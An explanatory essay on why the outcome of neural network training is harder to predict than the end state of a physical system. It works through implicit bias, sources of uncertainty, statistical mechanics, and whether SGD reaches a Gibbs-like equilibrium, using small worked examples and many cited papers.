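# Why it is harder to predict where neural network training ends up than where a physical system settles

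## What is being predicted when we ask where training ends up?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, known as weights. Training sets these weights automatically. A computer runs the network on example data, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of fragments of text. Each step is plain arithmetic that an engineer can log in full, but nobody can predict in any detail how the finished network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. A physicist can predict how a glass of ice water will end up, even though it has far more parts than a network, roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and no one tracks them.

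The question matters because people make confident claims, both alarmed and reassuring, about what advanced AI systems will want or do. Every such claim depends on an assumption about where training leads. If nobody knows where it leads, the people making these claims need some other reason to be confident.

### The vocabulary of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the network's fixed layout, which specifies the numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures the network's error on its training objective. Training adjusts the network to lower this number.

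The learning rule starts from the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small, randomly chosen batch of data at each step.

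Randomness in training comes mainly from how software draws the starting weights and shuffles the examples. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices. *PolyPythias* (2025), for instance, retrained five sizes of a family of small language models with nine new seeds each, keeping the rest of the training setup the same.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or with a loss that favours the answers people prefer, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning therefore starts where pretraining ends, and the starting point can matter a great deal, even in a very small model.

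### A model with two weights

Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its gradient has the same entry for both weights, w₁ + w₂ − 1, so every step changes both weights by the same amount.

A run that starts from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 has an output of 0 and an error of 1, so the first step moves both weights to 0.1. The error is then 0.8, and the second step moves both weights to 0.18. The error keeps shrinking by a fifth with each step, and the run ends at (0.5, 0.5). A run that starts from (0.9, −0.3) has an output of 0.6. The missing 0.4 is split equally between the two weights, so the run ends at (1.1, −0.1).

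Both end points have zero loss, but on the input (1, 0) the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.1. The training example doesn't favor either model, because every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits it perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs, and they form a straight line.

The starting weights determine the result. Both weights always move by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes during training. It stays at 0 in one run and at 1.2 in the other, and the final output on (1, 0) is (1 + w₁ − w₂)/2. Gradient descent therefore ends at the point on the line nearest to where it began.

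*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats this as a question of selection, since many solutions fit the data and the training method determines which one is reached. A preference among equally good fits is called inductive bias, and it can come from the architecture as well as the training method. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this preference "implicit bias" when it arises from the path through weight space, as it does here.

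Anyone who knows the starting weights in this example can predict the result with a line of algebra, so the example does not show that training is unpredictable. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) finds the same close dependence on the starting weights in linear networks that fit numerical targets. But when the task is to sort examples into cleanly separable classes, the weights grow without limit, in a direction that does not depend on where they started. The example does show that zero loss can leave behaviour on new inputs completely undetermined, and that something other than the data must then determine it.

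### Four meanings of the outcome

"Where training ends up" can refer to the final weights, the final loss, the function the network computes, or the mechanism that computes that function. Being able to predict one of these often doesn't let us predict the others.

The final weights are the hardest thing to predict and usually the least interesting, like the position of every molecule in the glass. *Where Training Goes and Its Stability*, an MIT lecture by Beneventano, uses a model with output θ₁θ₂x. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have the same product, so they give the same output for every x. Real networks have far more ways to change the weights without changing the output, such as reordering the units within a layer along with all their connections.

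Forecasting works best for the final loss. Simon and colleagues count neural scaling laws, simple formulas that relate loss to the size of the network and its training data, among the field's successes. But training doesn't always reach a low loss. In a 20-unit network described by Beneventano, gradient descent on the full dataset stopped at a poor solution, while SGD continued through flat regions to a better one.

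The function is the complete relation between inputs and outputs, so it includes off-distribution behaviour, meaning what the network does on inputs unlike its training data. Most people mean the function when they ask what an AI system will do. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that isolates the difficulty. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the network openings that broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still balanced the counts.

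Openings like that have probability zero in the training data, so the network's behavior on them doesn't affect the loss. The ordinary transformer balanced the counts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. Two other models, trained with an extra signal from helpful or poisoned examples, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the counts at very different rates.

The experimenters deliberately pushed the extreme models to their extremes, so the result shows how much variation the loss allows, not how much ordinary runs vary. But the 43.7% still needs an explanation other than the loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports a related result in language models, where networks with nearly equal pretraining loss differed in how well they carried over to later tasks. Larger networks did better than smaller ones at equal loss.

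Even a complete description of the function would not determine the internal mechanism. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks with two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x. Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and W₁x is the network's internal representation of the input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible table, changes the internal representation to QW₁x but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel in the product. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the internal representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still got every answer right. But networks that have to keep working when noise disturbs their weights must use representations that reflect the structure of the task.

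*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its output over the whole input space. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained with SGD to reproduce the first network's picture. The evolved network built the image from reusable parts, whereas the SGD network scattered and tangled the same information across its units. Changing individual weights produced far more coherent variations on the picture in the evolved network. Kumar and colleagues concede that this is a toy domain, and because the comparison is between two search methods, it is weak evidence of how far two SGD runs would differ from each other.

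Mechanism matters even when two networks' outputs agree, partly because training often continues. Reizinger and colleagues point out that networks with identical functions but different weights can respond differently to fine-tuning. Mechanism also matters because nobody can test a large language model on every input, and knowing how the model works is one of the few sources of evidence about its behavior on untested inputs.

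### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster's uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the process itself, or epistemic, meaning it comes from what we do not know or cannot compute. Better theory or evidence could reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds both on the coin landing heads and on "kichwa" meaning head rather than tail, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

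When the two-weight model is trained from a random start, the only uncertainty about where it ends up is aleatoric. Suppose the seed draws each starting weight from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the draw, the correct forecast for the trained model's output on (1, 0) is a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. No better analysis can narrow this forecast, but the uncertainty disappears once the starting weights are known.

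Knowing the random seed barely helps us predict how a large network will behave after training. We could replay the run if the hardware and software performed the arithmetic in exactly the same order, but we would be observing the result rather than predicting it. Nobody has a formula that derives the trained network's behaviour from its starting weights and data, so most of our uncertainty remains and is epistemic.

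Repeated runs can measure the aleatoric part, at least in networks that take little enough compute to train many times. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting, each repeated with 100 seeds, for 18,600 runs in all. Each training recipe produced a distribution of performance, often not a bell curve. The forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. The paper also cites earlier work in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount a machine can represent led to substantial differences in performance.

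The literature does not use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uniformly. Coakley and Gundersen treat variation between seeds as aleatoric. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, class it as epistemic because better optimisation or averaging over several networks reduces it. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also classes it as epistemic. The disagreement is mostly about which quantity is uncertain. Haußmann and colleagues want to know the true relation between inputs and outputs, and scatter between trained networks is one source of error about that relation. "Aleatoric" is the natural word for a forecast of the training run itself, because the draw of the seed is a chance event within that run.

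Even then, whether a process counts as random depends on the level of description. Haußmann and colleagues observe that a die roll is random only for someone who does not track the die's exact motion. A computer's random numbers are like the die in this respect. Radioactive decay is different because, according to standard quantum mechanics, there is no further detail to track.

### Known weights, unknown behaviour

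Given some conditions on the system, a physicist can predict the end state of a glass of ice water without knowing its microstate, the position and velocity of each molecule. The physicist uses a tested theory of the macrostate, a description by a few aggregate quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that fits very many molecular arrangements equally well.

A neural network presents the reverse situation. All its weights are recorded and its update rule fits on one line, but no theory of comparable reach predicts its behaviour from them. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the architecture, the data and the learning rule interact nonlinearly and involve an enormous number of quantities. They argue that a physics-like theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging, and they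 can point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians have solved exactly. They also grant that models which keep the full nonlinearity of real networks each capture only part of how those networks behave, and that no framework unifies these models so far.

Predicting where training ends up is hard partly because nobody knows which aggregate quantities to use to describe a network. Two glasses of water with the same volume, temperature and pressure will behave alike in any ordinary test, whatever their molecules are doing. Loss, the obvious candidate, doesn't summarize a network this well. The transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained had the same loss but handled "abaa" very differently.

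## How can statistical mechanics know the end state without following the molecules?

Suppose someone drops 20 g of ice at 0 °C into 200 g of water at 60 °C, in a vessel that lets no heat escape. The ice melts, and the water settles near 47 °C. Anyone can work this out in advance from two laboratory measurements: melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, and warming a gram of liquid water by one degree takes about 4.18 joules. The heat that the warm water gives up must equal the heat that the ice takes in, first to melt and then to warm up to the final temperature T:

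200 × 4.18 × (60 − T) = 20 × 334 + 20 × 4.18 × T

Collecting the terms gives 43,480 = 919.6 × T, so T is about 47.3 °C.

Conservation of energy gives us this equation, but it doesn't explain why the whole glass ends up at one temperature. The total energy would be the same if the ice stayed frozen, or if it grew colder while the water around it grew hotter. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its parts, explains the single temperature by counting arrangements.

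The count takes place in an abstract space where a single point specifies the position and momentum of every molecule. Each point is a microstate, and each macrostate, such as "all liquid, at 47 °C", occupies a region of the space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) gives the Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate as

S = k log(size of its region)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Since k is so small, even a modest difference in entropy means an enormous ratio between the sizes of two regions. In our glass, the ice gains about 37.8 joules per kelvin of entropy by melting and warming, and the hot water loses about 32.5 by cooling. The net gain of 5.3, divided by k, is about 3.8 × 10²³. The final macrostate's region is larger than the initial one's by a factor of e raised to that power, a number with more than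 10²³ digits.

We can predict the water's final temperature without following its molecules because almost every microstate with the right energy is a microstate of lukewarm water. The thermometer gives the same reading whichever of these the glass is in, so our vast uncertainty about the molecules leaves almost no uncertainty about the temperature.

### Five conditions behind the prediction

The forecast depends on five conditions. The molecules' motion must preserve the measure we use to compare regions, the system must reach the large region, a few variables must be enough to describe the system, fluctuations must be small, and experiments must confirm the results.

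A measure is a rule for assigning sizes to sets of states. Liouville's theorem shows that volume is a suitable measure for any system that obeys Hamilton's equations, a standard form of the laws of mechanics without friction. As a set of starting states evolves, it may stretch and fold, but its volume never changes. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) explains that we want this property because our notion of what is typical should not change with time. A marble rolling in a bowl with friction lacks this property, at least if we describe it only by its position and speed. It comes to rest at the bottom from every start, so a large region of states shrinks to a point, and we can't use the original sizes of regions to predict where the marble will be.

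Preserving volume is not enough to get a system into the large region. The traditional argument appeals to mixing, which means that a system's starting point eventually stops affecting where it is likely to be, and that it visits its accessible states in fixed proportions. A mixing system would spend most of its time in a region that fills most of the space, so we would expect to find it there. But mixing is a very demanding condition. It implies ergodicity, which means that over unlimited time a system divides its time between regions in proportion to their size, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even the ideal gas, the standard textbook example, isn't ergodic. Ergodicity also works far too slowly to explain why ice melts in minutes. *Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) points out that it begins to matter only once the system has passed more or less densely through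 the whole space, which for ordinary objects would take longer than the age of the universe.

Many physicists therefore rely on a weaker claim, typicality, which is that nearly all the available microstates look alike on a large scale. If a system starts in a rare microstate, almost every microstate it could move to is a common one. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Jos Uffink object that the size of a region of microstates cannot explain why a system moves into it without some assumption about the dynamics, while Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert deny that the argument needs one. The objection seems right, since if the molecules never moved, the region of lukewarm microstates would be just as large but the ice would never melt. But for water the missing assumption is mild, because its molecules constantly collide and pass energy on.

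A forecast based on typicality is overwhelmingly probable but not certain. The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards, so if someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule in the 47 °C water, the ice would form again. But the microstates that lead back to ice make up a negligible share of the total.

The next condition is that a few macroscopic variables are enough to predict the end state. For our glass, these are the masses, the starting temperatures and the pressure. If one of two glasses with identical readings also had salt dissolved in its water, they could end at different temperatures, and we would have to add salt concentration to the list. Physicists found the right list by learning which measurements gave consistent predictions, since they couldn't identify it just by inspecting the equations of motion.

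Fluctuations are small because of concentration, the tendency of an average over many parts to stay very close to its expected value. Bricmont (2019), in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, explains this with coin tosses, where the exact sequence of heads and tails is the microstate and the number of heads is the macrostate. In 100 tosses the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points, and in a million tosses by only 0.05. The relative fluctuation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parts. Our glass holds about 7 × 10²⁴ molecules, so its relative fluctuation is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, or well under a billionth of a degree. For systems of around 10²⁰ particles, *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* puts the probability of typical behaviour at around 1 − 10⁻²⁰⁰. Concentration requires the parts to be reasonably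 independent. If a million coins were glued together so that they all landed the same way up, the share of heads would be as uncertain as in a single toss.

Finally, physicists trust statistical mechanics largely because it has a long record of experimental success, which matters more than people tend to assume. The figures of 334 and 4.18 joules come from measurements of heat, and the prediction of 47 °C would be impossible without them or a very good substitute. The theory's foundations are still in dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a field with several schools of thought and no generally accepted framework. Lanford's theorem, a celebrated rigorous result, shows that Boltzmann's equation for a dilute gas follows approximately from the underlying mechanics, but only for about two fifths of the average time between a molecule's collisions. In *How and why does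 statistical mechanics work*, Singh (2011) observes that the standard method of averaging over microstates agrees very well with experiment, but argues that ergodicity, the usual textbook justification, has nothing to do with this success.

### The Gibbs distribution and free energy

Our sealed glass keeps all its energy, but most objects exchange energy with their surroundings. For an object in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T, the Gibbs distribution gives the probability of a microstate with energy E:

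probability ∝ exp(−E/T)

Here T is in units of energy, so Boltzmann's constant isn't needed. If one microstate has T more energy than another, it is about 37% as likely as the other.

Individual low-energy microstates are therefore the most probable, but there are usually far more high-energy ones. Free energy puts the two effects on one scale. Suppose a macrostate contains e^S microstates, each with energy E. Its total probability is proportional to the number of microstates times the weight of each:

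e^S × e^(−E/T) = e^(−(E − TS)/T) = e^(−F/T), where F = E − TS

The macrostate with the lowest free energy F is the most probable. The energy E and entropy S both grow with the number of molecules, so in anything large enough to see, even a small difference in F per molecule makes one macrostate overwhelmingly more probable than another.

For example, melting 18 g of ice raises its energy by about 6,010 joules and its entropy, now in ordinary units, by about 22 joules per kelvin. At 10 °C below freezing, which is 263 kelvin, the TS term rises by about 5,790 joules. Melting would raise F by about 220 joules, so the water stays frozen. At 10 °C above freezing, the TS term rises by about 6,230 joules. Melting lowers F by about 220 joules, so the ice melts. The calculation doesn't use how the water got to that temperature or how long the change will take.

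### Jaynes and the appeal to ignorance

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that we read equilibrium probabilities as statements about our knowledge. On this view, a forecaster should choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the known facts, because it assumes the least about everything else. Suppose all we know about a loaded die is that its rolls average 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Maximising the entropy gives a probability of about 5% for rolling a one and about 35% for rolling a six, with each face about 1.45 times as likely as the face before it. If the known fact is instead a system's average energy, the same procedure yields the Gibbs distribution, which has the same exponential pattern.

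The derivation is short and needs no assumptions about mixing. But *Maximum Caliber* (2017) records that critics asked whose ignorance the entropy was supposed to measure, and why ignorance should matter to a quantity we can measure in a laboratory. One critic, quoted in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), a collection of letters by the physicist Christopher Fuchs, asks how our ignorance of an ice cube's microstate could be part of the reason it melts. The cube would presumably melt even if we knew where every molecule was.

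*Entropic Inference* (2012) defends Jaynes's side by pointing out that a judgement made from incomplete information can still be objectively right or wrong, depending on whether it succeeds empirically. That answers the charge that the probabilities are arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why they succeed. Bricmont accepts that the probabilities are in a sense subjective, but goes further by arguing that the law of large numbers gives some large-scale events a probability so close to one that we can treat them as facts. On his account, we have explained an event if we would have predicted it from what we knew about the past.

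Bricmont's argument is strongest where the counts are most lopsided. In our glass, giving the microstates unequal weights would change the forecast only if the weights were skewed by a factor with about 10²³ digits. But the choice of weights can matter a great deal in a problem with a few dozen possibilities, or in one where nobody knows how to count them.

Ignorance alone also gives us no way to tell a good set of possibilities from a bad one. *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability* (North, 2010) argues that even our success with fair coins needs an empirical explanation, and that no principle of indifference can establish in advance that the two sides are equally likely. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) similarly objects that maximum entropy gives an appropriate distribution only in quite specific circumstances and depends heavily on the starting assumption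 used to represent complete ignorance. Anyone who gives equal weight to every goal that a future AI might have faces the same difficulty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection that is easier to test. Jaynes's procedure ignores how the system moves, so it can assign probability to states the system cannot reach. If the dynamics confine a system to a small part of its state space, a forecaster who doesn't know this will make a confident but wrong prediction.

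### Glasses, a chain of springs and a drug

Ordinary window glass fails to reach equilibrium. When a liquid cools quickly enough, its molecules slow down before they can arrange themselves into a crystal, and they stay in a disordered arrangement that is effectively solid. The crystal has the lower free energy, so a forecast based on equilibrium would be wrong on any practical timescale. Temperature and pressure are also no longer enough to describe the material, because its properties depend on its history. Two pieces of glass with the same composition can differ in density because one cooled faster.

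A system can fail to reach equilibrium even when it isn't cold and sluggish like a glass. In the mid-1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanisław Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of up to 64 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put the energy into one smooth pattern of vibration and expected the nonlinearity to spread it evenly over all the patterns. Instead, the energy spread to a few of them and then returned almost entirely to the first, in a nearly periodic cycle.

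Fermi wrongly expected this chain to reach equilibrium quickly, even though its equations were completely known and Liouville's theorem applied to it. Later work found that the chain does reach equilibrium, but only after a much longer time, and researchers still disagree about why. Someone who followed Jaynes and knew only the total energy would have made the same mistake. The result also supports Frigg and Uffink, because the size of the equilibrium region was not enough to bring the chain to equilibrium in a reasonable time.

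The HIV drug ritonavir shows that equilibrium theory can be right about which state is most stable and still be of little help. Abbott Laboratories began selling the drug in 1996 in capsules based on Form I, the only crystal form then known. As *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* recounts, a more stable form, Form II, unexpectedly appeared in the capsules in 1998. The molecules were the same but packed together differently, and the new crystals dissolved so poorly that the capsules failed their tests and Abbott had to withdraw the drug temporarily. Once Form II had entered a laboratory, nobody there could make Form I any more.

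Form II was always the more stable form. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* gives its advantage as roughly 2 to 3 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. That is only about T per molecule, but a visible crystal contains so many molecules that equilibrium would overwhelmingly favour Form II. *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity* explains that Form II went undetected because it nucleates slowly, meaning that the first tiny crystal rarely forms. Once crystals exist, they can seed new ones. The same paper lists three crystal forms of pure ritonavir, several forms in combination with other molecules, and a glass.

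*The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field* concludes that nobody could have predicted the crystallisation of Form II. The same form is more stable at every temperature, so the chemists had no transition between the two forms to observe as a warning. The conclusion may be too strong in general, because researchers can now search by computer for the ways a molecule might pack, and such a search can find a form that nobody has yet observed. But ranking the forms by free energy would still not show when the first crystal of Form II would appear.

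Even the stability ranking of crystal forms depends on the circumstances. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, recovered the lost Form I of ritonavir by grinding the drug in a ball mill under suitable conditions. Grinding reversed the order of stability, which they attribute to the size and shape of the crystals and to changes in the shape of the molecules. For very small crystals, temperature and pressure alone do not determine which form is most stable.

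It is fairer to compare neural network training with well-characterised equilibrium systems than with physics as a whole. Physicists can predict where the ice water will settle because they know which variables matter and which end states are possible, and they can draw on more than two centuries of measurements of heat. Without those advantages, they too have to look at a system's history, run the experiment, or wait and see. There is reason to doubt that training is a well-characterised equilibrium system. Huang and Deng (2027) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the noise in SGD is generally stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights and the data, so the process need not have a Gibbs distribution to settle into.

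## Does neural network training reach anything like thermal equilibrium?

Large training runs probably stop too early to reach anything like thermal equilibrium. One idealised version of training does settle into a Gibbs distribution, with the loss in place of energy, but the noise in ordinary training has a different structure, which changes the distribution that training tends towards. If ordinary training did settle into that Gibbs distribution, we could forecast its outcome much as a physicist forecasts the ice water. We would only need to know which kinds of network have a low loss and how many weight settings produce each kind, not where a run started or which path it took.

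### Where the temperature comes from

The idealised version is Langevin dynamics, named after the physicist Paul Langevin. Each step follows the gradient and then gives every weight a random kick of the same typical size:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient + √(2ηT) × kick

At each step, every weight gets a new random kick drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The number T sets the strength of the kicks and acts as the temperature.

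To see why, picture a very large number of runs of a model with a single weight w, and let p be the density of runs near each value of w. The gradient carries runs downhill, while the kicks spread them from crowded places to sparse ones. If the steps are small, the net flow of runs past any point is

current = −p × (slope of L) − T × (slope of p)

If this current is zero everywhere, then (slope of p)/p equals −(slope of L)/T. The only distribution that satisfies this is the Gibbs distribution, p ∝ exp(−L/T). The same calculation works for any number of weights. For example, if two equally wide valleys have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, then at a temperature of 0.005 the lower valley contains e⁴, or about 55, times as many runs as the higher one.

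Physicists use the term "detailed balance" for the condition of zero current. Under this condition, every small move happens as often as its reverse, so a film of the weights at equilibrium would look just as plausible played backwards.

SGD adds no deliberate kicks, but its small batches make each step noisy. If the gradient varies from example to example with variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, and the random part of each step has variance η²σ²/b. Setting this equal to 2ηT, the variance of a Langevin kick, gives

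T = ησ²/(2b)

The ratio of learning rate to batch size acts as a temperature, so doubling both leaves the temperature unchanged. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) cites evidence that networks trained with large batches still perform well on new data if the learning rate is raised in proportion to the batch size.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trace the view that SGD reaches equilibrium to Welling and Teh (2011) and Mandt and colleagues (2017). This view assumes that the noise is Gaussian, with the same constant strength in every direction, and that the loss has no flat directions. Under these assumptions, SGD eventually samples weights from the Gibbs (or Boltzmann) distribution, so it approximates Bayesian inference.

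The temperature can be useful even where those assumptions fail. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers at different temperatures and with different spreads of starting weights. They found three regimes: one where the network learned well, one where the starting weights were so large that the gradients almost vanished and learning jammed, and one where the fluctuations were too strong for the network to learn. But they write that we should treat networks in training as non-equilibrium systems.

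### Uneven noise and circulating currents

Batch noise varies in strength from place to place. If the loss is flat but the noise has twice the variance on the left as on the right, runs leave the left more readily, so in the long run the density of runs on the left is half that on the right. The Gibbs distribution would give both sides the same density, because their loss is the same.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solve a case in which a model multiplies an input by a single weight to predict a noisy target. The loss is a parabola, so the Gibbs distribution would be a bell curve. But the gradient noise grows as the weight becomes large, and the long-run distribution has much heavier tails, which fall off as a power of the weight with an exponent that depends on the learning rate and batch size.

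With a single weight, the probability current can still be zero everywhere. With two or more, noise that is stronger in some directions can keep probability circulating indefinitely. Take the loss ½(x² + 3y²), where x and y are weights, and suppose the noise always pushes both weights by the same amount. The noise might push a run along the diagonal from the minimum at (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient then pulls y back faster than x, so the run returns close to the x-axis, through points such as (0.37, 0.05). Played backwards, the run would move out near the x-axis and return along the diagonal, which this noise would never produce.

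Detailed balance therefore fails. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, probability keeps circulating clockwise around the minimum even after the distribution has stopped changing. In that distribution, x and y have a correlation of about 0.87, whereas they would be independent under the Boltzmann distribution exp(−L/T).

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise in three small image classifiers and found it confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the available directions. Part of the reason is that the batch gradient is an average of the gradients for single examples, so its noise can only point in directions that those gradients span. A network with more weights than training examples must therefore have some directions with no noise at all.

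Chaudhari and Soatto (2018) write the long-run distribution of SGD as proportional to exp(−Φ/T) and prove that Φ is the loss only if the noise is the same in every direction. Otherwise, Φ and the loss can have minima in different places, so the most probable weights need not be at a minimum of the loss. The exponential form alone tells us little, because we can write any distribution p that way by defining Φ as −T log p. The proofs assume that a unique long-run distribution exists, and that the part of the motion not explained by Φ moves probability around without accumulating it anywhere.

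To look for the circulation, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, for 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs and analysed the rest for repeating patterns. Independent jitter would contain all frequencies equally, but they found extra slow components, and the weights stayed correlated over very long stretches. The gradient over the full dataset fell by only a factor of about 3. These results fit the theory that the weights move in closed loops. But a slow drift along nearly flat directions could also produce long correlations, so I give more weight to the direct measurements of the noise than to the evidence for loops. Corlouer and colleagues also credit Kunin and colleagues (2023) with showing that the weights can oscillate around critical points, where the gradient is zero, in a steady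 state with circular currents.

### Adding noise to the two-weight model

The model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ had no batch noise because it had only one training example. We can add noise by keeping the input at (1, 1) and setting the target at each step to 1 plus a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gradient still has the same entry for both weights, so the noise always changes them by the same amount and never moves them along the line of solutions, where one weight rises as the other falls.

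With a learning rate of 0.1, the sum w₁ + w₂ follows a simple rule:

new (sum − 1) = 0.8 × old (sum − 1) + 0.2 × error

After a few dozen steps, the sum w₁ + w₂ fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, regardless of its starting value. The difference w₁ − w₂ never changes, however long training continues. On the input (1, 0), the output therefore fluctuates around 0.5 for the run that started at (0, 0) and around 1.1 for the run that started at (0.9, −0.3), each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

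Langevin noise would push the two weights independently, so the difference between them would wander at random and the final weights would gradually stop depending on where the run started. The run still wouldn't reach equilibrium, because the line of solutions is infinitely long and the loss is the same everywhere along it, so exp(−L/T) cannot be scaled to give a total probability of 1.

Practitioners often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would change this result. If each step shrank the weights by one part in 10,000, the difference would halve about every 6,900 steps and both SGD runs would end near (0.5, 0.5). The weight decay, rather than the noise, would have removed the effect of the starting point.

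Noise can also erase the starting point without weight decay, if the solutions form a curve. Take Beneventano's model again, with its weights now called u and w and its output uwx. Let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. A step then changes u by −ηgw and w by −ηgu, and multiplying out the squares gives

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − w²)

In the limit of very small steps, the η²g² term is negligible and gradient descent leaves u² − w² unchanged. But with noisy targets, g never settles at zero, so the small reductions in u² − w² add up over a long run of SGD. If the learning rate is 0.01 and g² averages 1, u² − w² halves about every 6,900 steps. A run that starts at (2, 0.5), where u² − w² is 3.75, ends up fluctuating around (1, 1).

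Ziyin and colleagues call the general result the law of balance. In their simulation of this model, u² − w² stayed constant under gradient descent without noise and shrank to zero under SGD. It grew without limit under Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to gradient descent. So SGD and Langevin dynamics can move the same quantity in opposite directions, however low the temperature. If the model can fit every example exactly, g is zero at the solutions, so u² − w² stops shrinking there and the final weights still depend on the starting weights.

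The law applies to any network in which we can multiply one group of weights by a number and divide another by the same number without changing the output. This includes networks built from ReLU units, a common type of unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network, the overall sizes of the two layers' weights became approximately equal.

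This loss of memory is less useful for forecasting behaviour than it looks. The law of balance makes only the final weights more predictable, since (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) compute the same function. In the w₁ + w₂ model, the difference between the weights does change the output on new inputs, but SGD noise never changes that difference.

### A Boltzmann law with a different energy

SGD can still obey something like the Boltzmann distribution if we give up the idea that the loss is the energy. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, prove a result of this kind for a broad class of losses. They group the critical points into connected sets, which may be minima, maxima or saddles, and work out what fraction of its time SGD spends near each set. For a small, constant learning rate, and to a good approximation,

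share of time near a set ∝ exp(−E/η)

where E is the energy of the set. To define it, they use the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probability of rare events. Moving from one set to another may require a long run of unlikely batches that push the weights uphill, and each such move has a cost, which is higher the less likely the batches are. The energy of a set is the lowest total cost of a network of moves that leads there from every other set.

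SGD spends more time near valleys that are easy to enter and hard to leave. Suppose there are only two valleys, A and B. The energy of A is then the effective barrier from B to A. If that barrier is 0.2 and the barrier from A to B is 0.3, then at a learning rate of 0.01, SGD spends e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as long near A as near B.

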